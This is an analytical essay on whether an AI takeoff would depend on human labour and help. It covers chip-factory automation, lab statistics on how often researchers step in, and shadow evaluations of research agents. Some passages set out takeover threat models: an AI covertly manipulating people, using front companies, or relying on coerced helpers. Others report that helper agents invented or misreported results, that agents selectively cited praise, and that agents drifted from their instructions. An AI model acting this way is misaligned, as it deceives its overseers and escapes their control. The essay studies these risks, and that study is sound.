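Chip companies are trying to use robots for more of the physical work in their factories. Samsung has set up a team to do this, and Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* that it will probably start with maintenance because that work still depends so much on engineers. Samsung and its rivals SK Hynix and Micron are reportedly agreeing on how to recharge factory robots, as a step towards factories without people (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). Boston Dynamics will start testing its humanoid robot Atlas at GlobalFoundries in early 2027, its first trial outside the car industry, according to The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026).

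These projects support Cotra's claim that companies want to automate, and Lee's that it takes a long time. SEMI blames missing standards rather than the technology for the slow progress, though its own work writing standards may influence that view. It found that factories start using common standards, on average, more than eight years after the industry recognises that it needs them. If the eight years began in 2026, robots would take over this maintenance around 2034. That would leave about two years to automate the mines, the power plants and ASML's 5,100 suppliers by Cotra's date, unless companies automated them at the same time as the maintenance, as she expects.

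### Kruel's circle

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel argues that an AI without advanced nanotechnology (tiny machines that can build almost anything) would have to rely on existing industry. It couldn't become more intelligent until new hardware arrived, so it would have to win support from across the economy with the intelligence it already had. It would also have to manipulate a great many people without its creators noticing. Manufacturers depend on one another, so tricking a few people would not produce a chip factory, and the rest would ask questions and soon get suspicious. Kruel guesses that secretly controlling a whole world of people would take a brain the size of the moon.

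An AI has a partial way out of this circle, because it can also become more capable by making better use of the chips it has. The step about suspicion is weaker still. It assumes that the AI must act in secret, but AI companies buy chips for their models openly. In 2011, one reader replied that an AI with a convincing business plan or a front company could borrow a significant share of the world's resources, then either repay the loan or seize power. Kruel's argument still applies to an AI whose plans its developer would oppose. Such an AI might rent some computers under a false name, but it could hardly build a chip factory without raising suspicion.

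Kruel also doubted that an AI could get around these limits by inventing nanotechnology. Cotra takes that route more seriously. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory work, which might produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, cite fruit flies as evidence that such copying can be fast, since two flies can become about 200, brains included, in eight days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and making something that can may take longer. Even on this route, the AI would probably need people to do laboratory work at the start.

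### Help from people who are willing

An AI that depends on people for physical work can still get that work done, without deceiving anyone, if they are willing to help. Its developer can install more chips, its customers can pay for them, and a technician can replace a burnt-out power supply for an ordinary wage.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects industry to expand rapidly, starting with AI directing human workers, and argues that this first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would follow, and could copy themselves about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on US industry and also estimates that a fully automated economy would double in roughly a year.

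Lee agrees with Cotra that an AI could run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee says it would take tens of millions of people, because the odd jobs that robots can't do are scattered all over the world, and a job at a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. Lee also hopes that people would refuse to live like this, though many might accept a well-paid job with an AI as the manager.

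As in the 100-step project, human labour limits progress as long as some jobs need people. If robots took over 99% of the work in chip production, the same workforce could support 100 times as much production, but further growth would have to wait until companies trained new workers or robots took over more of the last 1%. An AI might find ways of making things that avoid the human steps. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this with the Indian drug industry of the 1990s, which got round Western bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes, but notes that this too took years.

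### What people could withhold

If an AI needs people's help, they could refuse, and the effect would depend on how many people it needs and how easily it could replace them. Cotra worries about the point at which the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then get by with a few people whom it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Because their skills are scarce, the workers who make ASML's optics could probably do more to stop the supply of advanced chips than a much larger number of warehouse staff.

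Refusing to make new chips would work slowly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, estimate that chips improve about 1.5-fold a year for the same money, that spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and that algorithms become about three times as efficient. Better algorithms have the same effect as a larger stock of chips, so the three rates multiply:

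1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

Over three years this comes to a factor of about 1,400. If people stopped making chips and a tenth of the existing ones failed each year, 73% would be left after three years. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, those chips would do about 20 times as much work as the whole stock did at the start. Algorithms might well improve more slowly with fewer chips for experiments, but an AI that had already learned to do its own research could probably continue for some time, although cutting off the electricity would stop it much sooner.

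### Which takeoffs need new hardware

A takeoff could begin with better software on existing chips and move on to new hardware later, or not at all. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three cases by which work AI has taken over. The last column of the table applies their distinction to the obstacles in this section.

| What drives progress | Work that AI must take over | Main delay | Where people could still hold it up |
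|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | Electricity and repairs in data centres |
| Software and better chips | Also chip research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | Also the running and maintenance of existing chip factories |
| Software, better chips and more factories | Also all physical work, from mining to building and running factories | Years to build a new factory | Any job that robots can't yet do |

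Most of the supply version therefore applies to the cases that need new hardware. A software takeoff doesn't require new mines or factories. People still have to repair existing data centres and keep the power on, but these are familiar jobs that the owners already pay people to do. Obstacles in research itself are the most likely to stop a software takeoff. Cotra writes in her newsletter that if agents had to replace all the human researchers now, she thinks they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she wouldn't be totally shocked to be wrong.

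A software takeoff might also fade before it got very far. Davidson and colleagues give it about an even chance of accelerating once AI does all the research. They raise this to about 75% if AI also improves chips, and to about 90% if it builds the factories too, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as much. They call these numbers very rough, and leave out regulation and conflict. The cases most likely to accelerate are the ones that depend most on physical work. In those cases, people in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have a say, along with the American owners of the chips.

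How much software could achieve alone depends on how much more efficient it can become. The same study estimates that software could become about 10¹² times as efficient before reaching physical limits. That would take 25 years at the recent rate of threefold a year, or two and a half years at ten times that pace.

In one of the study's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and AI has to wait for new chips and factories. In another, software improves a millionfold or more, and the AI finds much faster ways to build factories. Such an AI would be far better at designing robots than anyone is today, but it would still have to make the first ones in factories that people had built and mostly still ran.

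## How to measure how often people still step in

Nobody has tested Cotra's guess that progress would soon stop if agents had to replace every human researcher, but AI companies have begun to publish how much their agents do without help. These figures are the best evidence so far on the rescue version of the objection, but they are easy to misread because a low rate of human intervention can come from capable agents, easy tasks or a generous way of counting.

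### What goes into the rate

An intervention rate is the number of tasks in which a person stepped in, divided by the total number of tasks. To calculate it, someone has to decide what counts as stepping in, how hard each task was, and whether it succeeded.

Suppose an agent is repairing a data pipeline. An engineer gives it a password, tells it which of two datasets to use, corrects a wrong guess about the fault, and approves the repair. Depending on the definition, that is four interventions, one task with an intervention, or one rescue (the correction). For its September 2026 data, OpenAI counted the tasks with one or more interventions but did not define "intervention". By that measure, a task that needed one password counts the same as one that needed twenty corrections.

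OpenAI measures a task's difficulty by the estimated time a person would take to do it. If these estimates are double the true times, a three-hour task is put in the 4–8 hour group, and agents look better at long tasks than they are. METR gets more reliable times by having skilled people do the tasks, though it had to estimate the times for some of its newest tasks because they were so long.

OpenAI judges success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. The company excludes tasks whose outcome stays uncertain and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The classifier can also judge a task too early. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign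 error undermined an argument, and it revised fourteen others. A classifier that had judged those manuscripts on October 6 might have passed all of them.

### Unaided work at OpenAI

OpenAI found that agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths between January and July 2026. But in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one intervention.

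In November OpenAI published the share of tasks that its agents complete without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this share rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks worth 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks worth 4 to 8 hours. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided much more often at monitoring training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%).

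The September and November figures have different denominators. If agents attempt 100 tasks worth 4 to 8 hours, finish 35 alone and 45 with help, and fail at 20, unaided completion is 35%, as in OpenAI's October figure, while 45 of the 80 successes, or 56%, needed help. The failure rate is 20%, not 65%. The summary above Udinmwen's article on the November report mistakenly counts every task not completed alone as a failure. It describes 25% unaided success as agents that "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", though some of those tasks may have succeeded with a person's help.

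OpenAI's agents did better on the longer tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. Their 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones, which take twice as long, but they achieved 35%. This agrees with Hamilton's finding that the risk falls as a task goes on, although researchers may instead be picking their long tasks more carefully.

The share of tasks that need human help can fall even as people step in more often overall. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI now run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Suppose a researcher used to give agents five tasks a day and helped with four, and now gives them 20 and helps with ten. The share has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the researcher steps in more than twice as often. An autonomous takeoff would require both the share and the count to reach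 zero, while a fast takeoff with human help requires only that people can keep up with the requests.

OpenAI also looked at how often its researchers ask other teams for technical support, a simpler measure that may be closer to the rescue version. Posts in one of the main internal channels for such requests have declined, and as far as the company knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. Colleagues say coding agents are excellent at troubleshooting research infrastructure. People used to fix these faults, many of which were presumably unforeseen. But the evidence is partly anecdotal, and a researcher still had to notice that an experiment was broken and give the problem to an agent.

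### Three tasks, or three tries at one

Whether 46% is high or low depends on what surrounds the task. If a project needs three such tasks and the outcomes are independent, the survival formula gives the chance that an agent finishes all three unaided:

0.46³ ≈ 10%.

If the project needs only one task and the agent has three independent tries at it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.54³ ≈ 84%.

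With three tries at each of three tasks, the agent gets through the whole project about 60% of the time. Retries therefore raise its chance of finishing from poor to fairly good, and they take little time when the agent works faster than a person.

The calculation assumes the agent recognises its failures. An agent that takes a wrong result for a right one stops after the first try, and its chance stays at 46%. The calculation also assumes the tries are independent. If an agent always solves 46% of the tasks and never solves the rest, a hundred tries are no better than one. Real agents probably fall between these cases, but we can't tell where from OpenAI's completion rates.

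Averaging across kinds of work can also overstate how often an agent finishes without help. The average of 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the serving code is 52%, but an agent that has to do both succeeds unaided only about 20% of the time, if the outcomes are independent. Three tries at the serving code would raise its chance on that part from 25% to 58%. People will probably stay involved longest in the kinds of work where agents do worst, and a whole cycle of AI development includes every kind.

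### Why the published figures do not average

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In Anthropic's example, Claude diagnoses, repairs and tests a broken pipeline, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Anthropic counts this as a task that Claude led, though OpenAI might count the engineer's answer as an intervention.

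Anthropic also weights tasks by the time people would spend on them. If Claude leads nine one-hour tasks and a person leads one that takes 16 hours, Claude has led 90% of the tasks but only 36% of the work. Part of the estimate comes from Claude's own ratings, and a model that overlooks its own mistakes may also overrate how much it led.

Google DeepMind measures the share of code changes that need human involvement. In October 2026, it reported that about 88% still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both can be true because a person can steer and contribute to a change that AI mostly wrote. For example, someone might tell an agent to try another approach and then rewrite five lines out of a hundred.

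METR measures the difficulty of what an agent can do alone. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, it estimates how long a human expert takes over each task and fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In its simplest form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and *T* is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest had been about an hour, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, as Newsroom America's *METR's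 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

| Figure | What it measures | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 46% and 35% | Share of delegated tasks that agents finish unaided, for tasks worth 2–4 and 4–8 hours | Choose the task and decide what to do with the result |
| Anthropic: 26% | Share of all AI research work that Claude leads, weighted by human working time | Give a broad prompt, supervise, and do a minor part of the task |
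| Google DeepMind: 88% | Share of code changes in which a person steers or contributes | Anything from a short instruction to most of the work |
| METR: up to 27 hours | Length of task that a model completes half the time | Prepare the task and a way to check the answer |

Averaging the three companies' percentages of work done without a person (12% for Google DeepMind, derived from its 88%, 46% for OpenAI and 26% for Anthropic) gives 28%, but this isn't a meaningful figure because the percentages cover different work. OpenAI's leaves out the work that researchers keep for themselves, while Anthropic's includes it. If researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that half unaided, agents would do 23% of the whole without help. Comparing the companies fairly requires knowing the share of work that each one delegates and using a common rule for what counts as unaided.

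The widest gap is between METR's tests and work inside the companies. With a β of 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish three-hour tasks 90% of the time, about twice the rate at which OpenAI's agents finish tasks of roughly that length unaided. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An extrapolation to the best model of September 1 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. That is plausible, since Hamilton's formula, fitted to OpenAI's 46% and 35%, puts 80% reliability at about ten minutes.

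Naam concludes that real research is far messier than the benchmarks and that forecasters should rely on the companies' data. That seems right about what agents can do unaided today. But critics have pointed out to Naam that the 80% measure is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could have completed. METR tests models on tasks that people have also done, whereas researchers try many ideas that turn out not to work, so a human researcher would also score badly on this measure. If one delegated task in ten is impossible, an agent has to finish 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it can reach 80% only by finishing all the rest, and its 80% horizon shrinks to almost nothing.

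### How the numbers can mislead

The measured rate at which agents finish tasks alone can depend heavily on how unclear outcomes are counted. If the records of 1,000 tasks show 300 that agents clearly finished alone, 300 that they clearly didn't, and 400 with unclear outcomes, leaving out the 400 gives a rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It is probably below 50%, because clear outcomes are most common where success is easy to check, and agents do best at that kind of work. Tasks with unforeseen obstacles may well be over-represented among the 400.

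Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the share of tasks an agent finishes can rise even if the agent doesn't improve. For example, an agent that finishes 80% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones will finish 23% overall if 19% of its tasks are routine. If people learn what it is good at and 51% of the tasks they give it are routine, it will finish 46%. That matches the whole rise OpenAI measured from March to October. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned. Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve the problem, since a routine task and an unfamiliar one can both take three hours.

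The same habit can hide progress. Suppose a better agent finishes 95% of routine tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones, so researchers make 90% of its tasks unfamiliar. It still finishes about 46% overall. METR's method avoids this by giving every model the same fixed set of tasks, but it uses tasks that somebody prepared for a test.

Interventions for convenience make agents look more dependent than they are. A researcher who sees an agent using a slow method may correct it to save an hour, even though it would have finished the task alone. OpenAI's classifier can detect that a person stepped in, but it is much harder to establish that the help was needed. A company could test this by withholding help on randomly chosen tasks. If agents finish 35% of tasks unaided in normal use, but 55% when nobody answers them, then people gave unnecessary help or got in the way in at least 20 of every 100 tasks.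 If the figure stays at 35%, the help was probably necessary. This experiment would provide better evidence about the rescue version than another year of ordinary usage data, though it would waste some expensive computing time.

Work that researchers never delegate, by contrast, makes agents look more independent than they are. OpenAI's agents do hardly any high-level planning, so they have few chances to fail at it. A company's agents could complete 100% of their tasks unaided while people chose every task. If an unforeseen obstacle came up, a researcher might see that the old plan wouldn't work, think of another, and delegate its parts. The company would then record new tasks but no intervention.

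There are some signs of change even here. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, and the staff it interviewed credited those ideas to people. But they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, though they still criticised the agents' research judgement.

Some restrictions have little to do with ability. For example, Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together. Claude's share of the work could then fall even if its abilities stayed the same.

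### Outside checks on Anthropic

Companies can also ask their staff how much help the agents need. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an internal survey about the use of Claude Opus 4.6 to argue that the model posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. In its May review of the report, METR thought the cited results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and their framing needed work. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

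Even a unanimous result is imprecise when the sample is small. If none of 15 people thinks that a model could replace a researcher, up to 18% of all staff could still think so, at 95% confidence. One missing answer counted as a no would make up 7% of the sample. The respondents may also all be wrong, which a bigger sample wouldn't fix. OpenAI's survey of 101 people has a similar weakness. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, but nobody had to make the trade.

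METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation also suggested that the model couldn't do research alone in key fields. Its more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. A survey only about whether a model can replace people would not measure that speedup.

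METR staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to examine the speed-up directly. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

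Outsiders can check only part of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment was also not a controlled experiment. Anthropic's own estimates had been closer to a doubling than the public could tell. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two, but also said the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

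In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

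All of this could happen while people still step in. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them, though researchers see "signs of life". By the formula for projects with human steps, if AI did its share of the work ten times as fast as people, the overall pace could double with people still doing 44% of the original work.

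## How to test agents on research with no known route to an answer

Much of the work that people still do at AI companies comes without instructions. For example, a researcher who wants to know why a promising method has stopped helping has to decide which experiments might reveal the reason. Unforeseen obstacles also come without instructions, so whole research projects are a better test of the rescue version than routine tasks. But it can be hard to tell whether an agent has done one well.

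### Known routes and checkable answers

The most important features of a research task here are whether anyone already knows a route to the answer and whether a program can check that answer.

| | A program can check the answer | People have to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Route known | Turning a published proof into a form that a computer can verify | Explaining a finished proof so that mathematicians understand it |
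| Route unknown | Making a model train faster, or proving an open conjecture | Answering an open question about how AI models behave |

Agents can make a lot of progress when they have a known route to the answer and a way to check their work. In August 2026 a team at Anthropic asked Claude to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude had a known route to follow. Agents worked in parallel for eleven days, writing intermediate statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem.

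An unforeseen obstacle usually belongs in the bottom row of the table, but it could be in either column. Anyone can see whether a repair works after a training run crashes, but if a new model scores well and people find it less useful, somebody has to judge what would count as a repair.

Most tests of AI research use tasks that a program can check, since these are easy to grade objectively. The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues consider this a weak measure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, once had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that were accepted. If each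 paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the main question of a paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

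They did this with two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers could control separately by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would sound only if a change in the data reduced accuracy, without access to the correct answers for the new data.

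Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of model credits, more credits for renting chips, its own computer and full access to the web. It could delegate work to other agents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents did very well at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. Eleven collaborators had predicted beforehand whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Nine expected that it would, but this didn't happen.

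People intervened three times. They repaired a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for clearer rewrites of the finished papers. Only the bug was a technical obstacle. It crashed the agent's session, and the repair restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its files. This happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other. An agent can hardly repair a crash that stops it from running, but a second agent monitoring it might be able to.

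The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 4 is a borderline acceptance, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper a 1. The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals it tried don't work, but called the conclusion "a huge leap".

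Both reviewers were still impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human teams had started with. The agents had good ideas at the start, so their problems came later. Africa was also interested in the side result that a model trained to copy only the style of harmful answers did not become harmful in general.

### What went wrong after a setback

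The agent working on personality had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. After five hours the first method showed some promise, and the agent dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible.

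Kirgis and colleagues count this as two failures. First, the agents did not backtrack: they often reran single experiments but never scrapped the project and started again. Second, they responded to setbacks with little creativity. When an experiment failed, they mostly added qualifications or chose a less ambitious hypothesis, rather than redesigning the experiment, building a stronger test of the same idea or looking at the question differently. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

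The agents may have wrongly abandoned many ideas because they tested them on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data. If two of an agent's six ideas would work, but each test has only a 30% chance of detecting a working idea, the agent will discard both 49% of the time. With an 80% chance, it would discard both only 4% of the time. The agents had enough budget for larger tests, since one spent only about a third of its model credits and the other about two fifths.

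The agents also received criticism from their own AI reviewer, which read the drafts over about fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that Africa and Nguyen later raised, but it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The reviewer might also reject every paper, which can't be ruled out because it had no good paper to judge.

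Three other failures made matters worse:

a) Poor judgement of the standard required. The agents' own reviews mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside AI reviewer was much more lenient than the rest, and both agents cited its praise in their final reports.

b) Poor awareness of time and money. The agents could check their budgets at any moment, but one announced that it had finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

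c) Instruction drift, where an agent gradually stops following its instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have turned them down without a review. The agents also acknowledged the rules about time for exploration and later ignored them.

Reassuringly, the agents did not cheat. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which its helpers invented or misreported results.

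The collaborators disagree about why the agents responded so badly to setbacks. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early conclusion. The difference matters for the rescue version, because a scaffold that forces an agent to start afresh might free it from an early conclusion without human help, but wouldn't help an agent that has no better ideas. The agents in these tests could have made a fresh start by using helpers with no memory of the failed work, but they rarely did. Nobody tried having a person step in, for example by telling the TabPFN agent after 14 hours to test its ideas on better data, so we don't know how little human help would have been enough.

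### A second model, and much stronger ones

To see whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own coding agent. This agent found real data that had changed over time, a clear improvement on the first attempt. But it again relied on tests that were too small and made no new contribution. It also had the opposite problem with money: it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it began to scale up a candidate solution.

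Two papers are a very small sample. If agents succeed on questions like these with probability *q*, both papers fail with probability (1 − *q*)², so two failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. The low scores and the repeated pattern of failure are more informative than the number of failures, but they come from questions that one team chose. Africa and Nguyen also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves.

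The experiment had no human comparison on equal terms either. The original teams worked for months and used far more computing power, so we can't tell how a good researcher would have done with the same question in six days. More time might not have helped the agents, since they left much of their budget unspent. The agents also had to produce a paper and had no way to say that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to present a failure as a finding.

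In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the experiment, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate on recursive self-improvement. The core team includes people who doubt that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They chose some collaborators who disagree with them, released the reviews, and published the full records for one of the papers.

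The results are also quickly becoming outdated. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to use it, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on more papers, and to repeat such tests regularly. Newer models have since come out, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic judged Fable 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers in AI research. There is good reason to expect better papers from these newer models, but finding out how much better would take another shadow evaluation.

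### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

A program that checks success can help an agent escape a dead end, but doesn't guarantee it. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, asked agents to invent methods for the problems of five recent papers, and scored the results with code. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the existing methods in only one of 15 evaluations. Its failings were impatience, poor time management and overconfidence in weak hypotheses, much like those of the agents in the shadow evaluations. Yet in one run it surpassed the solution of a paper that a leading conference had singled out for praise. A reliable score lets a developer keep that run and discard the rest.

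AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI, uses such scores to improve itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to get a higher score on tasks such as training a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. A program grades each new version on data that the version has never had access to. If the grade is the best so far, the new version replaces the old one as the starting point for the next rewrite.

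In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites without human help and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The best of 99 noisy grades is partly luck, but the final version also matched or beat the human-built agent on four sets of tasks that had played no part in choosing it, including one on weather forecasting.

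Some of the changes address the weakness that made the shadow papers fail. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The improved agent chooses among five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution so far and develops it under a different strategy. This lets it leave a line of work that has stopped producing improvements without losing its progress. If recent attempts often crash, it adds the most common errors to its own instructions.

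One of AIDE²'s own scoring programs crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. AIDE² patched the program so that the other cases still counted, though it could have exploited the fault instead. This is a small example of an AI fixing a problem in its own improvement process without human help.

After their pilot runs for the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single case, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. AIDE² also proposed many changes that didn't help, but it had a grade for each and could discard them.

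It is less clear that AIDE² gets better at improving itself, which an intelligence explosion would require. It made its first two improvements within six proposals and needed another 38 for the last two. Of two further runs, one kept only two rewrites and the other only four. The AI models inside the system never changed, and the human-built agent wrote the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues tested a self-improved agent in that job. After three 50-step runs with each agent, the average grade was 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The runs varied too much to show which agent was better.

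### What a faster training run costs

A score also lets researchers compare the cost of agents with the cost of people. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. After interviewing two of the most successful contestants, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, which it valued at roughly $2,500.

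METR then let six models work on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Opus 4.8 matched what people would have achieved with the same money at a budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 did so at about $2,300. At larger budgets, people would have achieved more.

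These figures depend heavily on the estimate for people. If 1% costs people only $1,000, the break-even budgets fall to $120 and $160, and if it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR also thinks its setup wasted money, since experiments made up most of the cost. Even so, the agents' progress resembled the apple-picking model, with the easy improvements first and little afterwards. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but considered most of them small adjustments to settings that would be of little use for other models.

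The contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One recalled tinkering for about 20 hours before finding the first sign of an improvement. So long runs of failure are normal in this kind of work, and a good researcher needs to keep going despite them. GPT-5.5 was persistent in the sense that it produced about 650 variants, but most of them recombined the same few settings.

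### Who did what in mathematics

The most striking cases of AI finding a previously unknown route to an answer come from mathematics. In the best-documented cases, people chose the problems, and how much they guided the AI varied.

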